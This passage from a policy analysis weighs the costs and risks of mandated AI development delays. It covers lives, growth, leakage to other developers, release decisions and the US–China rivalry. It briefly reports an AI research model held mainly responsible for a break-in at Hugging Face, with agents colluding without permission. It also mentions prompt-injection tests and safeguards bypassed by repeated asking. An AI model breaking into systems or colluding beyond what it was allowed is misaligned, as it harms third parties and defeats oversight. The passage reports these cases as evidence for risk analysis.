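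A mandate based on a computing threshold would also cover biology models large enough to cross it. Legislators could exempt these models, but a system that can design vaccines may also help someone design a virus, so an exemption could remove the safeguard where it matters most.

### Deaths are irreversible

Deaths caused by a delay are irreversible, however few there are, whereas a company can recover lost sales and a government can compensate workers for lost wages.

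A time limit on the delay limits the number of lives lost, while an open-ended gate sets no maximum. If the benefits are delayed no longer than the model is, a 60-day review like the one in the American AI Security Act would lose at most 10.2 million lives (170,000 a day for 60 days), even if AI would have prevented every death. Under the illustration's assumptions, the number is 255,000.

The pass-through could occasionally be greater than 1. For example, if a model came out a month late and this made a drug company miss a yearly funding round, a trial might start a year late.

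Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some of these deaths could be reversed by preserving dying people's brains until medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a person this way, so a legislator can't count on it. Their main reply to the 170,000 figure is that superintelligence would kill the same people. That is a claim about the safety a delay could provide, and it doesn't reduce the number of people who would die waiting for a model that turned out to be safe.

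Amodei himself now favours some delay. *AI 'doomsday' debate* (Hindustan Times) reports that he still says not developing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits. But *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve safety. Under the illustration's assumptions, a delay of that length would lead to the loss of between 1.6 and 3.1 million lives.

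## How much economic output would a delay cost?

An economy that gets a technology late may eventually catch up with where it would have been, or it may stay permanently poorer. A permanent loss can be many times as large as a temporary one, so any estimate depends heavily on which the forecaster assumes.

### Postponed gains and permanent shortfalls

Suppose AI adds Δ to an economy's yearly growth rate, and a mandate delays that extra growth by D years. When the extra growth starts, output is about Δ × D lower than it would have been without the delay. The economy then grows as fast as it would have without the delay, so the shortfall stays at the same percentage until something closes it.

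The United States produces about $30 trillion a year. If AI raises growth by 0.1 percentage points, a one-year delay lowers output by about $30 billion a year. At 0.5 points, the shortfall is about $150 billion a year.

The shortfall closes by itself if AI's extra growth eventually runs out. Suppose the extra growth lasts ten years whenever it starts. An economy that gets AI on time has no extra growth after year ten, while one delayed by a year has it for one more year and reaches the same level. At 0.5 points of extra growth a year, the delay costs about $1.5 trillion in total, with no further loss once the delayed economy catches up. The postponement formula describes this case well.

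If AI raises the growth rate forever, the delayed economy never catches up. The percentage shortfall stays the same, so the shortfall in dollars grows along with the economy.

### When the total has no ceiling

Economists add up a permanent shortfall by discounting the later years. Let X be the shortfall in the first year, g the economy's growth rate with AI, and r the discount rate. The total is worth X/(r − g) today, as long as r is larger than g. The table applies this formula to a one-year delay, assuming 2 percent growth without AI and a 3 percent discount rate.

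| Growth AI adds | First-year shortfall | Total over 20 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $30 billion | $0.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $150 billion | $2.9 trillion | $30 trillion |
| 1 point | $300 billion | $6 trillion | No limit |
| 3 points | $900 billion | $22 trillion | No limit |

Once growth reaches the discount rate, each later year adds at least as much to the total as the year before, so the total grows without limit. Even when growth is 0.5 points below the discount rate, about 90 percent of the $30 trillion comes from losses more than 20 years away.

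The cost of delay has no upper limit only if growth stays high forever while the discount rate stays at 3 percent, and those assumptions may not hold. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that high growth from AI could push up interest rates around the world, and a higher discount rate would reduce the total cost.

The sum also assumes that faster progress does not shorten humanity's future. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a case where humanity ends once technology reaches a certain point. In that case, advancing progress by a year brings the end a year closer, and people lose more than they gain. By the same reasoning, a year's delay would give people an extra year.

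### Why growth forecasts differ so much

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts of US output differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

The disagreement is partly about which tasks AI can learn. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to help mainly with easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, which limits its effect to about 5 percent of output. He expects it to help less with hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, where it is difficult to tell whether someone has done the work well. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and expects AI to keep moving on to harder tasks. In his fastest scenario, the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

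AI Frontiers reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's projections, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.71 percent with Korinek's yearly rate. The difference between their yearly rates is more than 200-fold.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly businesses can adopt AI. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption, while those at the bank Goldman Sachs expect investors to pay for whatever earns a return. Adoption took about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

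The highest forecasts assume that AI will do research. Earlier technologies, such as electricity, made people permanently richer, but economic growth then returned to its usual rate. If AI can replace human researchers, the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of computers, and economic growth could keep accelerating. This assumption largely determines whether a delay postpones a gain or leaves a permanent shortfall.

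The next table shows how much lower yearly output would be at the end of a one-year delay, in a $30 trillion economy that grows by 2 percent without AI.

| Forecast | Growth AI adds each year | Yearly output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.07 points | $21 billion |
| OECD | About 0.5 points | $150 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | $450 billion |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | About 16 points | $4.8 trillion |
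| Highest forecast | 30 points | $9 trillion |

These figures are calculated as if all of AI's extra growth were delayed. A mandate that held back only new models would cost less, because existing ones would stay in use.

### What a little extra growth is worth

Even small changes in growth are worth a lot of money. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) imagined US growth per person rising from 2 to 2.1 percent for one year and then returning to normal. Each American would be about $90 a year richer, which comes to $30.6 billion a year for the whole country. Over the 25 years that the average American has left to work, this adds up to $765 billion.

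Clancy then added a gain in health. US life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years each year for decades, so 5 percent faster progress would add 0.005 years, or 1.8 days per person. At $282,000 per year of life, the lowest figure the US health department uses, those days are worth $479 billion across the US population. This brings the total to about $1.2 trillion, and a more detailed model that includes discounting and future generations gave the same answer. With the department's highest figure, $1.5 million, the simple calculation gives about $3.3 trillion.

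Séb Krier (2026), who has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind, uses this estimate to argue against pausing AI. He says a pause would give up an enormous amount of value over time, keep more people in absolute poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances. He allows that some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances.

Clancy's estimate supports Krier's point that small delays can be expensive, but it doesn't measure the cost of an AI pause. Clancy was writing about progress in general and used the 0.1 points as an illustration. The estimate also assumes that the country never makes up the lost growth. If it caught up after ten years, the lost income would be closer to $300 billion. Adding the health gain to a separate count of lives lost to a delay would count some of the same deaths twice.

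A more basic objection is that Krier's argument leaves out the harm a delay might prevent. Clancy valued progress that benefits nearly everyone, but new technology can also do harm. Faster progress in biology, for example, could bring forward both a vaccine and the tools to engineer a pandemic. By the same arithmetic, if a rushed AI model caused an accident that permanently lowered output by 0.1 percent, that would also cost $765 billion in income. The trillion-dollar figure is therefore a reason to take the cost of delay seriously, but it cannot show that a delay would be a mistake.

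### The stock market's loss

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated what a pause would do to share prices. In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, which slows progress fivefold and cuts spending on training by 90 percent. His model predicts that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would immediately fall by 27.8 percent, a loss of about $20 trillion. A year later it would still be 17.6 percent lower.

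| Companies | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 0.6% |

The length of the pause makes little difference. The immediate fall is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. This is partly because McCluskey assumes that regulation would continue after the pause and hold AI progress to half its unrestricted rate. Investors would be reacting to the rules they expected for the following decade as well as to the two-year pause itself. Looser rules after the pause would reduce the fall to 24.5 percent, and stricter ones would increase it to 30.3 percent.

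McCluskey's model assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. In the model, the AI revenue lost to a pause in 2040 alone would be $175 trillion, more than the world's current annual output. He describes some of his assumptions as fairly arbitrary. If investors expected much less from AI, they would lose much less from a pause.

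A fall in share prices is also different from a fall in output. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so adding the $20 trillion to an estimate of lost future output would count some of the same loss twice. Some of the lost profits would also have come at the expense of other companies. But a crash can itself do harm, because people who feel poorer spend less and companies find it harder to raise money.

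McCluskey expects the financial damage to create moderate political pressure to weaken a pause, but he thinks he will probably support one by the time it is politically possible.

### How much of the gain needs newer models?

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI capable of replacing human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. If this is right, stopping AI would eventually stop nearly all growth.

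But companies could keep using existing models while new ones were held back. A closer comparison would be a ban on larger power stations while electricians went on wiring houses. The delay would still be very expensive if only the withheld models could replace human labour, just as the ban would be if only larger stations could produce enough power. The cost of delay therefore depends on how much companies can still gain from the models they already have.

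Many companies have barely started using AI. Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* explains that the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In May, AI Frontiers reported that Census data showed use below 10 percent in most sectors. The overall share is higher. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited figures showing that it had grown from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, which means nearly four-fifths of firms still did not report using AI.

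Companies that use AI often see little effect on their earnings. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* reports that 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings, the same share as the year before. Among large organisations, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent, according to Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*.

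A separate survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries found even less effect. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports that 69 percent of their firms used AI, but 89 percent had seen no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Both surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations. Earnings are also an imperfect measure of AI's benefits, since competition may force firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

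Software gives more direct evidence because researchers can count what developers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and measured how many changes they made to their code after adopting each generation of AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number by 40 percent, interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

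Much less of this work reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. App stores received more new apps, but app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues blame the steps that still need people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. When the elasticity is below 1, adding AI work without adding human work can raise output only up to a limit.

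The gap may shrink over time. Quartz (2026) points out that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and developers may release some of the extra code later. The study also covers only public software, while much of the industry writes code for internal use.

Slow adoption, like slow clinical trials, reduces the cost of a delay only when there is a backlog. A company still learning to use its current model may not be ready for a better one, so it loses little by waiting. The Census and McKinsey figures suggest that many companies are in this position.

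Better models could also clear the backlog in adoption, because businesses hesitate partly over the unreliability of current models, and a model that made fewer mistakes would need less human checking. Delaying that model would then delay adoption as well as capability. The software study cannot settle this because, although the gains grew with each generation of tools, the tools changed along with the models inside them.

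McCluskey thinks existing AI is almost intelligent enough for robots to transform the economy, and that a pause would slow the remaining engineering only a little. If he is right, much of the growth people expect from AI would still happen during a pause.

### Lost services and catching up

Gan estimates what an AI developer's own customers would lose under a risk ceiling. In his model, they can lose because the developer moves computing power away from serving them or because better models arrive later. He compares several versions of his plan to do safety research before developing the model.

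| Plan | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Safety productivity needed (assumed value = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months of safety research first | 52% | 4.1% | 1 |
| 12 months first, then the usual safety share | 51% | 4.7% | 1.08 |
| 12 months first, then just enough safety research to meet the ceiling | 53% | 5.0% | 1 |
| 12 months first, then all spare compute on safety | 100% | 13% | 0.69 |

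The last column gives the lowest safety productivity at which each plan stays within the risk ceiling and meets the deadline. Plans that allow for less productive safety research cost more. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed value could choose the cheapest plan, while one that had to allow for productivity as low as 0.69 would need the most expensive.

The five-year losses look small only because Gan expects services to improve quickly. At full speed, customers would get 13.65 times as much value over five years as over the first two. A loss of 4.1 percent of the five-year value therefore equals more than half of the two-year value. A company that relied on AI to stay in business might not survive long enough to benefit from the later gains.

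The small five-year losses also depend on the developer catching up, which gets easier as computing power grows. Gan assumes that compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that resumes after a 12-month pause can do the same research faster than it could have a year earlier. If it paused at the start and then went back to spending half its compute on capability research, his equations imply that it would reach the final model only about five months late.

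A pause would then delay the final model by less than half the pause's length. But Gan assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the regulator does. If a pause cut spending on training by 90 percent, as in McCluskey's scenario, companies might order fewer chips and build fewer data centres. The developer would then have less compute for catching up, and the delay could last longer than the pause. A short pause with a known end date is less likely to discourage investors than one that might continue indefinitely.

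Gan's percentages cover one developer's services, so they cannot be converted directly into lost national output. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations may gain far more than it pays the developer, and a customer who loses access may be able to switch to another company's model.

### Who would pay?

A delay would cost some people much more than others. Shareholders in AI companies would bear most of the loss McCluskey estimates, while workers whose jobs AI would have replaced might keep their wages for longer. McCluskey expects voters' fear of losing their jobs to be a major source of support for a strict pause. Krier is more worried about the world's poorest people, who own few shares in AI companies but could benefit from faster growth.

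Some smaller AI companies say a freeze would protect their largest rivals. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few developers with the most computing power, money and customers.

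This depends on which models the rule stopped. If it stopped everyone from training a better model than they already had, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. But if it stopped only models more capable than today's best, the institute could catch up while OpenAI and Anthropic waited. That second kind of rule could increase competition, at least until the smaller companies reached the same limit.

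The cost of complying could still favour large companies. A hypothetical $10 million safety assessment would be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. Laws with high computing thresholds reduce this problem by exempting most small developers. The companies that spoke to NPR have a commercial interest in avoiding a freeze, and the leading developers may have one in supporting it.

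On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint relies largely on public statements from 12 September, when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement.

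Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. A mandate from Congress could deprive subscribers of as many improvements as a private agreement, but it would not be the kind of agreement the plaintiffs are suing over. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety together, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

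## Would development move to less careful developers?

If a safety rule covers only some developers, others may do the restricted work instead and do it less carefully. Climate policy has a similar problem. When one country charges its steel mills for the carbon they emit, customers may buy steel from a country that doesn't, and emissions there rise. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home.

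Leakage can also happen through fuel prices. A carbon charge reduces demand for coal and oil, which makes them cheaper for everyone else. Leakage can even be negative, because factories abroad may adopt cleaner technology that regulated companies invented.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola's *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026) combined predictions from 25 modelling studies, with leakage rates ranging from −8 to 90 percent and averaging 27 percent. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used data on manufacturing in 49 countries and found an average of 14 percent and a median of 3 percent. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025) puts the average at 13 to 25 percent. All these rates are below 100 percent, the point at which higher emissions abroad would cancel the entire domestic cut.

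Leakage tends to be lower when a scheme covers more of the world. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each additional 10 percent of world emissions covered lowered the predicted rate by about 4.7 percentage points. One study they cite predicted that if China joined the European Union's efforts, leakage caused by higher production costs would fall from 28 percent to 3 percent.

### The break-even

For AI, let q be displacement, the share of restrained development that other developers carry out instead. Let k be the risk they run in doing that work, as a multiple of the risk the restrained developers would have run. If the restrained work carried a risk of R, the rule removes R but adds back q × k × R. It lowers total risk only if

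q × k < 1.

Suppose 30 percent of the work moves to developers who run twice the risk. Then q × k is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so 60 percent of the original risk remains. If half the work moves to developers who run three times the risk, q × k is 1.5, and the rule raises the risk by 50 percent. The table shows how much of the original risk remains in these and other cases.

| Share displaced (q) | Same risk (k = 1) | Twice the risk (k = 2) | Three times (k = 3) | Five times (k = 5) |
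|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 90% | 150% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 150% | 250% |

A carbon leakage rate corresponds to q × k rather than to q, because it is measured in tonnes of emissions, which already reflect dirtier factories abroad. The average leakage rate of 27 percent therefore doesn't mean that 27 percent of production moved, and it can't be used to estimate how much AI development would move.

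Displacement also preserves some of the benefits that a delay would postpone. If 30 percent of the work moves and is just as useful to the public, the cost of delay falls by 30 percent. But if the work that moves becomes twice as risky, the safety gain falls by 60 percent. Whenever moving makes the work riskier (k above 1), displacement reduces the safety gain by a larger share than it reduces the cost.

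The formula covers only work that a mandate stops. If the mandate leads a developer to fix a model instead of withholding it, the work stays with that developer and becomes safer. The formula also adds risks together, which works for small risks but overstates the total when each developer has a large chance of causing the same catastrophe.

### How far behind the followers are

Nobody has measured q for frontier AI, and this year's voluntary pauses were too short to reveal it. The evidence on how far other developers trail the leaders is better. Much of it concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones.

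Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The tests included 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks against computer networks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the longer attacks.

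The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported similar results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table below adds findings, with their dates, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability, open-weight models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, open-weight models | 4 months |
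| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking ability, open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public test of software engineering and 36 points below it on a private test that CAISI wrote. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, though,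 so tuning may not explain all of the difference.

The same caution applies to dramatic claims of catching up. In May, Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei could still have been right, because a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and remain weaker at hacking.

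These gaps also look backward, measuring how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. If a rule held back the leader, the time the follower still needs would matter more, and it could be longer than the gap in the table. AISI warns, for example, that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April.

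None of these gaps measures displacement, which covers only the extra work that happens because of the rule, such as a project that investors move abroad or that a rival speeds up because it sees an opening. If Z.ai would build a certain model next spring whether or not OpenAI has to wait, the rule has not displaced anything.

A follower that doesn't change its plans can still make a delay less useful. Once it catches up, the dangerous capability exists despite the rule, and nobody has been able to use a more careful developer's model to prepare for it. A 60-day review is shorter than any gap in the table, so a follower would probably still be behind when the review ended. A gate that held the leader back for 18 months would give the follower much more time to catch up.

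### Copying the leader

A delay to the leader could also slow followers that depend on copying it. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers how developers with little computing power keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Ho doubts that followers make up for this by inventing better methods. Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can pay researchers more. Followers do copy ideas quickly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models, so Ho doesn't expect copied ideas to close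 a tenfold gap.

Ho thinks followers gain more from training on a leader's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, while researchers have needed only about 4 billion to transfer much of one model's reasoning ability to another. Ho guesses that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold, but he calls the evidence patchy.

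Followers also do a lot of their own work. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on training their final models, which they would not need to do if copying were enough. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's latest model is that the company is very good at building models. Its GLM series dates back to 2021.

If Ho is right, a gate on release would take away one of the followers' main shortcuts, because they can't easily distil a model they can't use. They could still learn from models already on sale and might catch up with those. After that, they would have to advance by themselves with much less compute. Displacement could then be negative, meaning that less development would happen elsewhere than without the rule.

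Cheaper chips could work against this. If regulated developers bought fewer chips, prices might fall and unregulated developers could afford more, much as cheaper fuel increases emissions outside a carbon scheme. US export controls limit how far Chinese companies could take advantage, although some rent chips abroad or smuggle them in.

International coverage also matters less the more followers depend on the leader. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models, NPR reported. The carbon studies suggest that including the largest outsider would cut displacement sharply. But if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, part of that reduction would happen without an agreement.

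### Are the followers less careful?

CAISI's tests suggest Z.ai's safeguards are weaker than those of leading American companies, at least against some kinds of misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software without any stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

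CAISI also checked whether outsiders could hijack a model by hiding instructions in the emails or documents it was reading. GLM-5.2 resisted this better than other open-weight models but less well than American closed ones. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability.

Differences in refusals matter less once a model's parameters are public, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers asked again a few times. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this after publishing the parameters. For misuse, k could therefore be well above 1 if development moved from closed to open-weight models.

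None of these tests gives a number for k. A model that answers twice as many dangerous questions doesn't necessarily cause twice as much harm, because the answers may be wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

The tests also provide little evidence about the danger of losing control of a model, which depends largely on how a company supervises its models internally. The leaders' own record on such supervision is poor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which found that an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. Agents also worked together without permission. OpenAI's September incident and the monitoring weaknesses described earlier are further examples of poor supervision.

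If the leaders are less careful than people assume, moving work elsewhere adds less risk than they expect, and k is closer to 1. But the public knows about these failures partly because OpenAI investigated them and published the results. A company that ran fewer tests or reported less would look safer than it was.

Followers may also be less dangerous for a time because their models are weaker. A poorly supervised model that can't break into a well-defended network does less harm than one that can. This advantage would shrink as followers caught up.

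Because there is so little evidence, the break-even is most useful for showing how much work would have to move, and how much riskier the other developers would have to be, for a mandate to backfire. If only a tenth of the restrained work moved elsewhere, other developers would have to run more than ten times the risk. If half of it moved, slightly more than twice the risk would be enough. A short review is unlikely to come near the break-even because it gives companies little reason to move their work, but a long halt that covered only one country could exceed it.

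### Does withholding a model delay attackers or defenders?

Even if no development moves to less careful developers, a rule that withholds a model may delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign substitute. A small hospital trying to protect its network may have none of these options. Commey models this problem for a company that has already built an AI system useful for both attack and defence.

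The company has four choices. It can

- keep the model on its own servers and control who uses it;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the parameters later;
- publish the parameters immediately with safeguards;
- publish them with minimal safeguards.

While the company controls access, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't find any, so publication helps them a great deal.

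In the model, a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year has one after t years with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model gives everyone access immediately, so it raises the group's chance of having the capability at that point by

e^(−λt).

A group that can find a substitute faster gains less from publication and loses less time to withholding. Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of controlled access, 61 percent of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. In this case, withholding delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

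Publication helps attackers more than defenders if defenders find substitutes faster. If attackers find substitutes at an annual rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication would raise the attackers' chance of access after a year by 82 percentage points and the defenders' by only 22. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, publication can help them more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

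Withholding a model can still be the better choice even when it delays defenders more than attackers, because it may stop many opportunistic attackers and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. To weigh these effects, Commey calculated which choice did the most good overall under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Choice | Best choice in |
|---|---|
| Publish immediately with safeguards | 43.6% of combinations |
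| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32.3 percent when he widened it. These percentages are not probabilities, because he chose the range instead of estimating it from data. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

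The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictions can hamper defenders. The company's security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is a single case, and the refusals came from safeguards on models already on sale rather than from a decision to withhold a model from release.

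A mandate could reduce the problem by letting selected defenders use a model before its general release. They would benefit only if they put their protections in place before attackers found a substitute and before the general release. If defenders finish this work at a rate of μ a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that a given defender gets protected in time during a head start of τ years is

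μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's illustrative values, a head start of 1.72 years gives a 72 percent chance. But if defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start gives an 11 percent chance, and even an unlimited one gives at most a one in nine chance. Commey therefore recommends tying the head start to results, such as tested software fixes and protected systems, rather than to a date.

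Finding a weakness is often much quicker than protecting everyone from it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Early access to a better model would help defenders only if they could also deliver fixes faster.

In Commey's model, attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This probably exaggerates the difference between them, because a new open-weight model becomes available to both on the same day. The better-equipped group may still be able to use it sooner. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised AI chips, which a government agency could probably obtain more easily than a small hospital could.

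## Would a delay forfeit a strategic lead?

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that it would hand America's lead in AI to China. They reason that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could use it to keep every rival behind permanently, so a delay of a few months might decide which country holds that power. The postponement formula would badly understate such a loss.

President Trump is the most powerful person to make this argument. When several AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, he responded "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*). He also told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). In November he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.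 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

In the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He still wants an extra year or two for safety work, which makes sense only if the United States can take that time without losing its lead or China slows down too. Susan Rice's proposed freeze would avoid the problem by binding both countries, if China agreed to it and complied.

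Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, objected to how Amodei described the rivalry, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar. His reply doesn't show whether China would slow down if the United States did.

A mandate would cost the United States its position only if five things were true:

- a rival is close behind;
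- the rival is pursuing the same goal;
- it would keep going if the United States slowed down;
- a lead in AI models turns into lasting military or economic power;
- the mandate's delay would be longer than the lead.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these is 80 percent likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true would then be about one in three, which would be a large risk if the loss were permanent.

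### Is a rival close?

China is close behind the United States by most measures. The tests described in the previous section put its best open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the leading American ones. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

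Whether China stays close depends partly on chips. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic has also argued that America and its allies start from a position of great strength and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in limiting their access to chips as well as a security argument for doing so.

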